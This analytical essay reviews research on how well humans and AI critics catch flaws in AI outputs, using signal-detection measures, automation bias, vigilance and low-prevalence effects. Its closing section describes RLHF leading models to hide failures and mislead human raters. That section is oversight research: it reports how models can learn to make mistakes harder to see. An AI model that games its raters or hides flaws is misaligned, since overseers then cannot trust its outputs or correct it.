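It was often unclear whether the EduPanel experts who accepted a planted error had noticed it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used errors that were much harder to overlook. The 1,339 Greek teachers in the study were each shown a student's exercise with five answers, a checklist that marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and a score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

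The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to one of four versions. The score of 5 supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and it was either too harsh (four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8) or too lenient (one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2). The researchers measured how many points the teacher's mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the score unchanged was off by 3.

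| Score of 5 was | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, AI's score | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh scores, the AI label made the gap 22% larger, after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties. The raw averages differ by about 14%.

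The label made no significant difference for lenient scores, but the interval includes an increase as large as the one for harsh scores. Goulas and colleagues report that the two effects differed significantly in a combined model. If the separate estimates were independent, the difference between them would not be significant, so it remains uncertain whether the label matters only for harsh scores.

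Teachers also left much of the error in place when they thought a colleague had made it. Some may have disagreed about what mark was fair, for example because they give credit for effort. But teachers were randomly assigned to the two labels, so this disagreement should be equally common in both groups and does not explain the label's effect.

### Seeing an error and leaving it

Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers on the checklist, so those who left the score at 5 were probably able to detect the error. Goulas and colleagues say the design isolates reluctance to overrule the AI. Yet they also conclude that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to detect subtle ones. A teacher who leaves a visible error uncorrected has not necessarily missed it. Subtle errors would be harder to detect, which would add to whatever kept these teachers from correcting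 the score.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The bias can affect what people perceive as well as what they report. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists judged mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Unlike the teachers, these radiologists had no checklist, so a wrong suggestion may have changed what they saw in the image.

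There are two main explanations for why the teachers let the wrong grade stand. They may have required stronger evidence to overrule an AI than to overrule a colleague, or they may have trusted the AI enough not to read the checklist carefully.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how reduced effort can produce this kind of result, though with an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, and could look up each figure's source. When it was told that only 3% of briefs contained an error, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. When it was told the true rate, none did. The model corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the remaining errors were ones it had missed by not looking up those lines.

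If the teachers had skipped the checklist, they would not have known whether the score was harsh or lenient, so the AI label should have widened the gap in both cases. It had no clear effect for lenient scores, which favours a higher criterion, but only weakly, because that estimate is so imprecise. Asking teachers afterwards how many answers were correct would have been a better test.

Goulas and colleagues' explanation is that a harsh AI seems competent. Teachers rated the grader on five qualities after marking, and perceived ability statistically accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou also says that people read strictness as competence. But Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both scenarios, though by a smaller margin for harsh scores. If so, a belief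 that the AI was more able can't explain why teachers deferred to it more than to a colleague. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had already done.

The label's effect was significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. But the differences between groups were uncertain, so this is only weak evidence that AI enthusiasts make worse overseers.

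### Why the experiment needs correct scores

Every score in the experiment was wrong, so there is no false-alarm rate and neither d′ nor c can be calculated. Suppose, for illustration, that every teacher either left the harsh score at 5 or corrected it to 8. The averages would then mean that 54% corrected a colleague's score and 47% corrected an AI's. Suppose also that teachers would wrongly change 10% of a colleague's correct scores. What the label did would then depend on how many of the AI's correct scores they changed:

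| Correct AI scores that teachers change | d′ for AI scores (1.4 for a colleague's) | c for AI scores (0.6 for a colleague's) | Main effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.4 | 0.8 | Higher criterion |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.7 | Lower sensitivity, slightly higher criterion |

Reliably distinguishing 7% from 10% would take more than 1,500 teachers per label if each teacher judged only one score. It would be better to have each teacher judge many scores, some of them correct. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a follow-up that tests whether extra information helps teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

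*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that studies of AI assistance can miss that an interface has changed how much evidence people require if they measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI.

### Long periods of checking

Researchers have had a similar dispute for decades over the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research to Norman Mackworth, whose experiments in the 1940s showed a robust decline after the first half hour. A break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

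Two studies from 1963 disagreed about the cause. Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion rose, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity (d′) fell. Parasuraman later argued that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions found declines in sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks.

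Some of those declines may be artefacts. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that a higher criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but false alarms cannot fall if there are none to begin with. Suppose a rater's true d′ stays at 3 while c rises from 1.3 to 1.8. The hit rate falls from 58% to 38%. If the rater sees 100 sound outputs in each period, the most likely number of false alarms is zero both times. A standard correction treats each zero as a rate of about 0.5%, so the measured d′ falls from 2.8 to 2.3 although the rater's sensitivity has not changed.

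Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they included names of other creatures, which produced more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to these similar words, the criterion still rose over time, but sensitivity no longer declined.

Lapses of attention can also distort d′ and c. If a rater with H = 0.80 and F = 0.10 stops reading for half the session and passes everything in that half, the overall rates fall to 0.40 and 0.05. As a result, d′ appears to drop from 2.1 to 1.4 and c appears to rise from 0.2 to 0.9, although the rater is just as perceptive when reading. Encouraging this rater to flag more readily would not help with the outputs they never read.

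Klein and Feltmate conclude that floor effects and lapses can create false declines in sensitivity, but that dismissing all such declines would go too far. Stanislaw and Todorov's view that factory inspectors usually change their criterion is therefore less secure than it once seemed. Most of this research also used simple sights and sounds, so it doesn't show how quickly people tire of checking AI-written reports.

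### AI overseers that rejected sound work

AI models can also become more or less ready to flag problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant. Each recommendation either met all the user's requirements or broke one, and when one was broken, a customer review that revealed the problem was always available. The researchers varied how much the assistant said about the checks it had supposedly made. In the most elaborate version, the assistant claimed to have double-checked one particular requirement, which was the broken one in the flawed recommendations.

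These are the combined results when the customer reviews did not indicate which restaurant they described:

| Assistant's account of its checks | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim to have double-checked | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

When given a longer account, the models rejected more good recommendations rather than being reassured into accepting bad ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to tell good recommendations from bad stayed about the same, but they became more inclined to reject.

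The evidence that sensitivity stayed constant is weak because the hit rate was already close to its maximum. The models missed about 4 of 285 errors without an account and none with a detailed one. If they had missed four again, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9. The problem here is the reverse of the one in vigilance studies. False alarms rose, but hits had almost no room to rise with them, so a lower criterion is hard to distinguish from lower sensitivity.

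The models' stated reasons help to separate a change in sensitivity from a change in the criterion for rejecting. In about 60% of the false alarms, the model's stated reason included being unable to tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated that problem and greatly reduced false alarms, while hit rates stayed high. This looks like an improvement in sensitivity, since the models became better at recognising sound recommendations. But even with labels, three of the models rejected more sound recommendations as the account grew longer, often because no review confirmed that the restaurant met a requirement. This suggests a lower criterion for rejecting.

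The effect varied greatly between models. Without labels, Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the two Claude models showed no clear trend. The study included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether longer explanations would make people more suspicious too.

### When flaws are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

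Kunar gives two main reasons why people miss rare targets. They stop searching sooner, and they want more evidence before they report a target. Eye-tracking supports the first reason, since people look at less of the image and more often never look at the target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) adds inattention as a cause. Professionals are affected too. When researchers slipped a mammogram containing a known cancer into radiologists' ordinary work, the radiologists missed the cancer 30% of the time.

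Landy's rule itself sets a higher criterion when targets are rare. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 would miss 16% of targets at a base rate of 50%, 54% at 10% and 90% at 1%. It would miss fewer if misses were worse than false alarms.

People may also be more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the same holds for AI outputs, reviewers who often find small mistakes could still miss an unusual and serious one.

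The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies in an earlier study improved detection of rare targets. That remedy, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar remedy on a commercial platform where people label medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. Participants also saw images with known answers, mixed in with the rest, and got feedback on them. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some participants and 50% for others.

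Participants in the 20% group missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the others, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 and a criterion (c) of about 0.4. The 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more of the others, as expected with a lower criterion. The cells that needed labels were equally rare in both groups, so the feedback must have caused the difference.

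The researchers also asked some participants for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They measured how far off these probabilities were on the feedback images and used that to correct the rest. Among participants whose feedback contained 20% cancerous cells, groups of nine who gave yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Groups who gave probabilities missed only about 9% after correction, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Many of their estimates were too low to count as a "yes", but they still contained much of the information needed to find the cells.

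Adding raters does not always help. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of cancerous cells when 10% of the cells were cancerous, and majority votes missed even more. Majority voting makes errors more likely when most people get the answer wrong. Flagging an image whenever any rater flags it would catch more cancerous cells but also raise more false alarms.

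### Better AI, weaker checking

As AI systems improve, flaws in their outputs become rarer, so reviewers may miss a larger share of them. If reviewers of 1,000 AI outputs behaved like the people in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the results would be:

| Outputs with a flaw | Share of flaws missed | Flawed outputs passed | Flawed outputs passed if reviewers always missed 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 | 35 |
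| 100 | 16% | 16 | 7 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 0.7 |

Improving the AI is still worthwhile because fewer flawed outputs get through, but reviewers catch a smaller share of the flaws. If we measured their hit rate on a test in which half the outputs were flawed, then applied it to an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, we would underestimate the number of undetected flaws by a factor of about four. The exact figures may not carry over from visual search to reading.

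Lijo reaches a more extreme conclusion from a model in which reviewers weigh the time they spend checking against the cost of a missed flaw. If a draft has a flaw, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Let q be the share of drafts with a flaw, R the minutes needed to repair one, and C the minutes lost if it goes undetected. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above

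q† = κ/(C − R)

and the best amount of time to spend is κ × ln(q/q†). With that much checking, the share of drafts that still contain a flaw afterwards is always q†, however good the AI is. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and C = 600, which gives q† ≈ 0.85%:

| Drafts with a flaw | Minutes of checking | Share of flaws missed | Drafts with an undetected flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 3% | 0.85% |
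| 10% | 12.3 | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |

Over most of this range, a better AI saves the reviewer time but does not make the finished work more accurate. The model assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate, never raise false alarms and face at most one flaw per draft. Lijo's AI reviewer matched the model only roughly, usually checking either every figure or none. When it knew that 2% of briefs were flawed, it checked nothing in about three quarters of its reviews. At 10% or more, it always checked everything.

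In this model, reviewers miss more flaws because checking has become less worthwhile, and they are neither careless nor biased. Making flaws easier to find would help more than telling reviewers to be vigilant. If they could find a flaw in half the time, for example because each figure linked to its source, q† would also halve.

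## AI assistance for raters: flaws revealed and flaws hidden

Another way to make flaws easier to find is to have an AI model read the output first and point out possible problems. This help can also test earlier verdicts. If raters pass an output and then find a real flaw in it with help, their earlier verdict reflected their own limits, either low sensitivity or a high criterion.

The test works only if someone can confirm the flaw is real without relying on the assistant, because AI critics sometimes invent flaws that raters may believe. Raters also need the same help with outputs that have no flaws, to check whether the help only makes them flag more. If raters still find nothing with help, the assistant may have missed the flaw too.

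### Critics that found more flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) reports an early version of this test, run at OpenAI. People wrote short summaries of one aspect of a long passage, some honestly and some with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other raters then listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms from a language model and could adopt any of them with a click. The writers of the misleading summaries checked whether each rater had found the planted flaw and whether the rater's other criticisms were valid.

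| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per misleading summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Model-written summaries that raters criticised | 54% | 78% |

Many of the unaided raters' passes therefore reflected their own limits. Even with help, though, raters missed 55% of the planted flaws.

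It is less clear whether help raised sensitivity (d′) or lowered the criterion. The button made criticising easier, which alone could make raters more willing to flag flaws. Suppose unaided raters would wrongly criticise 5% of sound summaries. Catching 27% of planted flaws would then give a d′ of about 1.0. To catch 45% with the same d′, raters would have to wrongly criticise about 12% of sound summaries, or 2.5 times as many. Invalid criticisms rose to only about 1.7 times their unaided level, which suggests some gain in sensitivity. But those criticisms were of flawed summaries, so their number is a poor substitute for a false-alarm rate.

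*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared AI critics with paid human reviewers on computer code. The critics were ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to point out problems in answers. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

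The study used two sets of bugs. Contractors inserted the first set into code that ChatGPT had written, and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set consisted of ChatGPT's own bugs, all of which an earlier rater had caught. These were more natural but easier to spot.

Both critics caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. For the natural bugs, contractors in blind comparisons preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries.

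The critics also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. In one example, CriticGPT found a real security hole in a function meant to restrict access to a single folder, but also overstated the danger of opening a file in read-only mode. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone but contained more invented or trivial problems, though fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews.

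McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT review a large number of ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor judged the answer again with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the criticism had revealed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

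These two percentages are not directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed a problem, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT objected to a quarter of the answers, its confirmed objections would cover 6% of all answers, the same share in which a second human reader found problems. There was no answer key, so contractors may also have accepted some problems that CriticGPT invented.

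### Better detection or more flagging?

The researchers could adjust how many comments CriticGPT made. Longer reviews caught more bugs but contained more spurious complaints, as a lower criterion would produce. Reviewers aided by CriticGPT did better than the model alone at any setting, so the combination was probably more sensitive. However, aided reviewers caught more bugs and also reported more false ones than unaided reviewers did, and a lower criterion could explain both differences.

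A less prominent experiment in the same paper avoids this ambiguity. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed a set of automatic tests and one that failed, and had to pick the one that passed. They had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Because they had to choose one solution, they could not score higher just by being more willing to flag flaws. Seeing an early critic's comments on both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy.

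This shows that a critic can miss the flaws that people need help with, but not that critics never raise sensitivity. The solutions to these hard problems came from sampling ChatGPT many times, while the critic got only one attempt at each and could not spot the remaining bugs.

OpenAI has since described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical deployment. OpenAI's later code reviewer, based on GPT-5.1-Codex, could look through a project's other files. It found more real bugs than GPT-5, and a smaller share of the issues it raised were spurious, which suggests higher sensitivity. This compares two AI reviewers, so it does not show whether people judge code better when they use the newer one.

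### Beating the model without checking its answers

People working with an AI can outperform it without detecting any of its mistakes, which complicates a well-known result from Anthropic. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studies how people might supervise a model that knows more than they do. The researchers used "sandwiching", in which they choose tasks that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model, and the researchers check the results against expert judgment or an answer key.

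Each participant answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either on exam subjects or on short stories they had only five minutes to read. When they could chat with the model, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results cover only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person in each group for outscoring the model without help.

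Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the conversations and found little sign of this on the exam questions. Participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

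Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a model gets 65% of four-option questions right, and a person knows the answer to 30% of them and guesses on the others. If their knowledge is unrelated, then:

- the person alone scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%
- the person, deferring to the model when unsure, scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 75.5%

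The person beats the model by about 10 points without evaluating any of its answers. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy yields 96.5%, an advantage of only 1.5 points. The advantage is even smaller if the person knows only what the model knows.

The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if the cross-examination helped. Conversation length also did not predict accuracy on the short stories, where people could contribute their own reading. But the reanalysis does show that a team can outperform its AI member without overseeing it well.

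### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, subjects in which few participants would know the answers. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. They gave an initial answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer.

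Each of the 192 participants saw one wrong model answer, and 72 rejected it, so the hit rate was 37.5% if a wrong answer counts as the flaw. The overall accuracy implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, so participants had some ability to recognise errors. But because correct answers were three times as common, participants rejected about 100 correct answers and only 72 wrong ones. When a participant agreed with the model, the chance that the model was wrong fell only from 25% to about 20%.

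People detected less than the 72 successes suggest. In 20 of them, the model contradicted its original answer during the conversation and argued for the right one, so the participant only had to follow it. In most of the others, people drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information by questioning the model in different ways.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly better than the other half's 69%. They did reject more of the wrong answers, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

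The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers from GPT-4, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up, and nobody had any other AI tools. Those with suggestions got 73% right and those without got 74%. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer. Experts considered only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead to productive research.

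Participants recorded their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and after their research. Reading a wrong answer made them more confident in it, and research raised their confidence further. This happened even in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. That may be right, but an unbiased reader could make the same mistake. A wrong answer can contain several true statements and one fatal error, and confirming the true statements gives a reader some reason to trust the conclusion more. Confidence also rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones, so participants could still partly tell them apart.

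Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 64% to 82%, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers. Some people who are good at research might therefore do better without seeing an AI's answer, but a randomised comparison would be needed to show this.

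### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

A much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), measured when people are right as well as how often. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and which answer to a factual question was correct. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

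Some raters worked alone. Others had one of two kinds of help:

- **Suggested answers:** Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification.
- **Divided tasks:** Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with divided tasks. But the effect of help depended on whether the model, working alone, had answered an item correctly. On items Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with suggested answers. On items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with divided tasks. On items the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with suggested answers and 11.5 with divided tasks.

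Per 1,000 items, the paper's percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Raters | Correct where the model was right | Correct where the model was wrong | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 |
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 |
| Divided tasks from Gemini | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 |

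When raters saw suggested answers, they gave 48 more correct verdicts on items Sonnet got right and 56 fewer on items it got wrong, a net loss of only 8. The losses matter more for oversight, because a correct verdict can prevent a mistake only when the AI is wrong. Raters with suggested answers would have corrected 44% fewer of Sonnet's errors.

The same figures give a rough estimate of sensitivity and criterion. Let a wrong model answer be the flaw, count a hit when the raters gave the right answer instead, and count a false alarm when they were wrong and the model was right:

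| Raters | H | F | d′ | c | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 37% | 24% | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 21% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 36% | 22% | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Divided tasks from Gemini | 22% | 11% | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.88 |

Raters given either kind of help had a much higher criterion for departing from the model's answer than unaided raters. Their sensitivity was about the same with divided tasks and lower with suggested answers. These values are approximate because they pool very different tasks. Unaided raters also had not seen the model's answer, so their "flags" were just answers that differed from it.

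With assistance, raters accepted more of the detailed unsafe robot plans, though they judged safe plans more accurately. They wrongly accepted 10.3% of the unsafe plans without help, 18.8% with suggested answers, and 15.1% with divided tasks.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one case, an AI's answer about eating disorders assumed that the user was male, but the AI then denied knowing anything about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive, which matched the answer key. Sonnet offered arguments for both views, and two of the three raters who saw them decided that the AI had been honest. Shi and colleagues chose this case for its large effect, so it isn't typical.

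Dividing tasks was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people. But on cultural knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

The comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. The groups may therefore have differed in ability or effort. But weaker raters should have done worse whether the model was right or wrong. These raters did better on items the model got right and worse on items it got wrong, as one would expect if they were following the AI.

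The effect also varied between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness, but suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions. The assistant could not search the web for the factual questions, although the model in the comparison could, so bad advice may explain some of the fall.

### What agreement with an assistant is worth

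If a rater and an AI assistant both pass an output, it may seem that two reviewers have checked it. How much the second pass adds depends on whether they miss the same flaws. Suppose that 20% of outputs are flawed, and that the rater and the assistant each catch 70% of flaws and wrongly flag 10% of sound outputs. If both pass an output, the chance that it is flawed depends on how closely their verdicts are correlated among flawed outputs and among sound ones:

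| Correlation between their verdicts | Flawed outputs both pass, per 1,000 outputs | Likelihood ratio of two passes | Chance of a flaw after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 18 | 0.11 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 0.23 | 5.4% |
| 1 (identical) | 60 | 0.33 | 7.7% |

A single pass from either the rater or the assistant would also leave a 7.7% chance of a flaw. So if the rater simply follows the assistant, the rater's agreement adds nothing, although the records would show two approvals. If the rater and the assistant share a blind spot, two passes provide almost no reassurance about flaws that fall within it.

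Unaided people can be valuable here even when they are less accurate than an AI. In Shi and colleagues' study, human and model errors were less correlated (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors (0.60). These correlations cover all items together, so they can't be applied directly to the table above. On seven of the eight sets of items, unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

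Using those corrections is harder. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters would have been right 78% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human or AI sources to choose between the two. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points worse than relying on the better source alone. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning that someone may be wrong, but it doesn't show who.

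Shi and colleagues suggest recording people's own verdicts before they see any advice, or showing them evidence without the AI's conclusion. Either might preserve more of people's independent corrections, though the study tested neither.

Errors that the rater and the assistant share do much less damage when the assistant reports a flaw. If it points to a bug and the rater confirms the bug by running the program, the output is defective, however similar their other mistakes may be. When neither finds anything wrong, the rater has no comparable way to check whether both have missed a flaw.

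## Training a model on the approval of its raters

Developers often train language models to produce outputs that people approve of. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate or compare a sample of a model's outputs. The developer then trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. The language model generates many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to produce more outputs like the high-scoring ones.

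Training a model on its raters' approval works well for qualities they can perceive, such as politeness or clarity. But a reward model also learns its raters' mistakes, as the preference model behind Claude 2 did when it favoured convincing wrong answers. If raters can't see a kind of flaw, outputs with that flaw get as much reward as sound ones, so training doesn't remove it. Approval from the same raters is then weaker evidence of quality.

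### What selection does to a hit rate

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs. Of these, 80 are sound, 10 have visible flaws that a rater catches 90% of the time, and 10 have hidden flaws that the rater catches 10% of the time. The rater also wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs. On average, the rater catches 9 visible flaws and 1 hidden one, which is a hit rate of 50%. Combined with the 5% false-alarm rate, this gives a d′ of about 1.6.

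Discarding everything the rater flagged leaves 76 sound outputs, 1 with a visible flaw and 9 with hidden flaws. The review was useful, because it cut the share of flawed outputs from 20% to about 12%. But nine in ten of the remaining flaws are hidden. If the same rater reviews the remaining outputs, they will catch on average 0.9 visible flaws and 0.9 hidden ones, which is 1.8 out of 10, a hit rate of 18%. Measured on these outputs, d′ is only about 0.7, although the rater is just as perceptive as before.

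A second pass would lower the chance of a flaw from 12% to about 10%, rather than the roughly 6.5% expected if the hit rate were still 50%. A second rater with the opposite strengths, who caught 90% of hidden flaws and 10% of visible ones, would lower the chance to about 2.4%.

Training can do more than discard outputs, because it changes what the model produces. Suppose that the model cannot do 20 of 100 tasks, and that before training half of its failures are visible and half are hidden. Visible failures earn little reward and hidden ones earn a lot, so the model might learn to fail in the hidden way every time. The table compares this with simple rejection, using rounded figures per 100 outputs:

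| Outputs | Sound | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | Hit rate | Passed by the rater | Chance that a passed output is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any selection | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 86% | 12% |
| Those that passed one review | 88 | 1 | 10 | 18% | 93% | 10% |
| After training that hides every flaw | 80 | 0 | 20 | 10% | 94% | 19% |

The rater passes almost the same share of outputs in the last two rows, but the outputs have improved in only one of them. In the other, the model is no more accurate than before and its mistakes are harder to see. A rising approval rate therefore can't show whether a model has improved.

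Repeatedly rejecting flagged outputs, without training the model, would slowly remove even the hidden flaws in this example, because the rater flags them slightly more often than sound outputs (10% against 5%). After ten independent reviews, hidden flaws would make up about 7% of the remaining outputs. But if raters flag a kind of flaw no more often than they flag sound outputs, more reviews won't make it rarer.

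### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval has this effect on real raters. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks that have known answers:

- **Reading.** The model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
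- **Programming.** The model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, of which there were 34 on average.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest official tests. This rule was meant to imitate raters, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot study.

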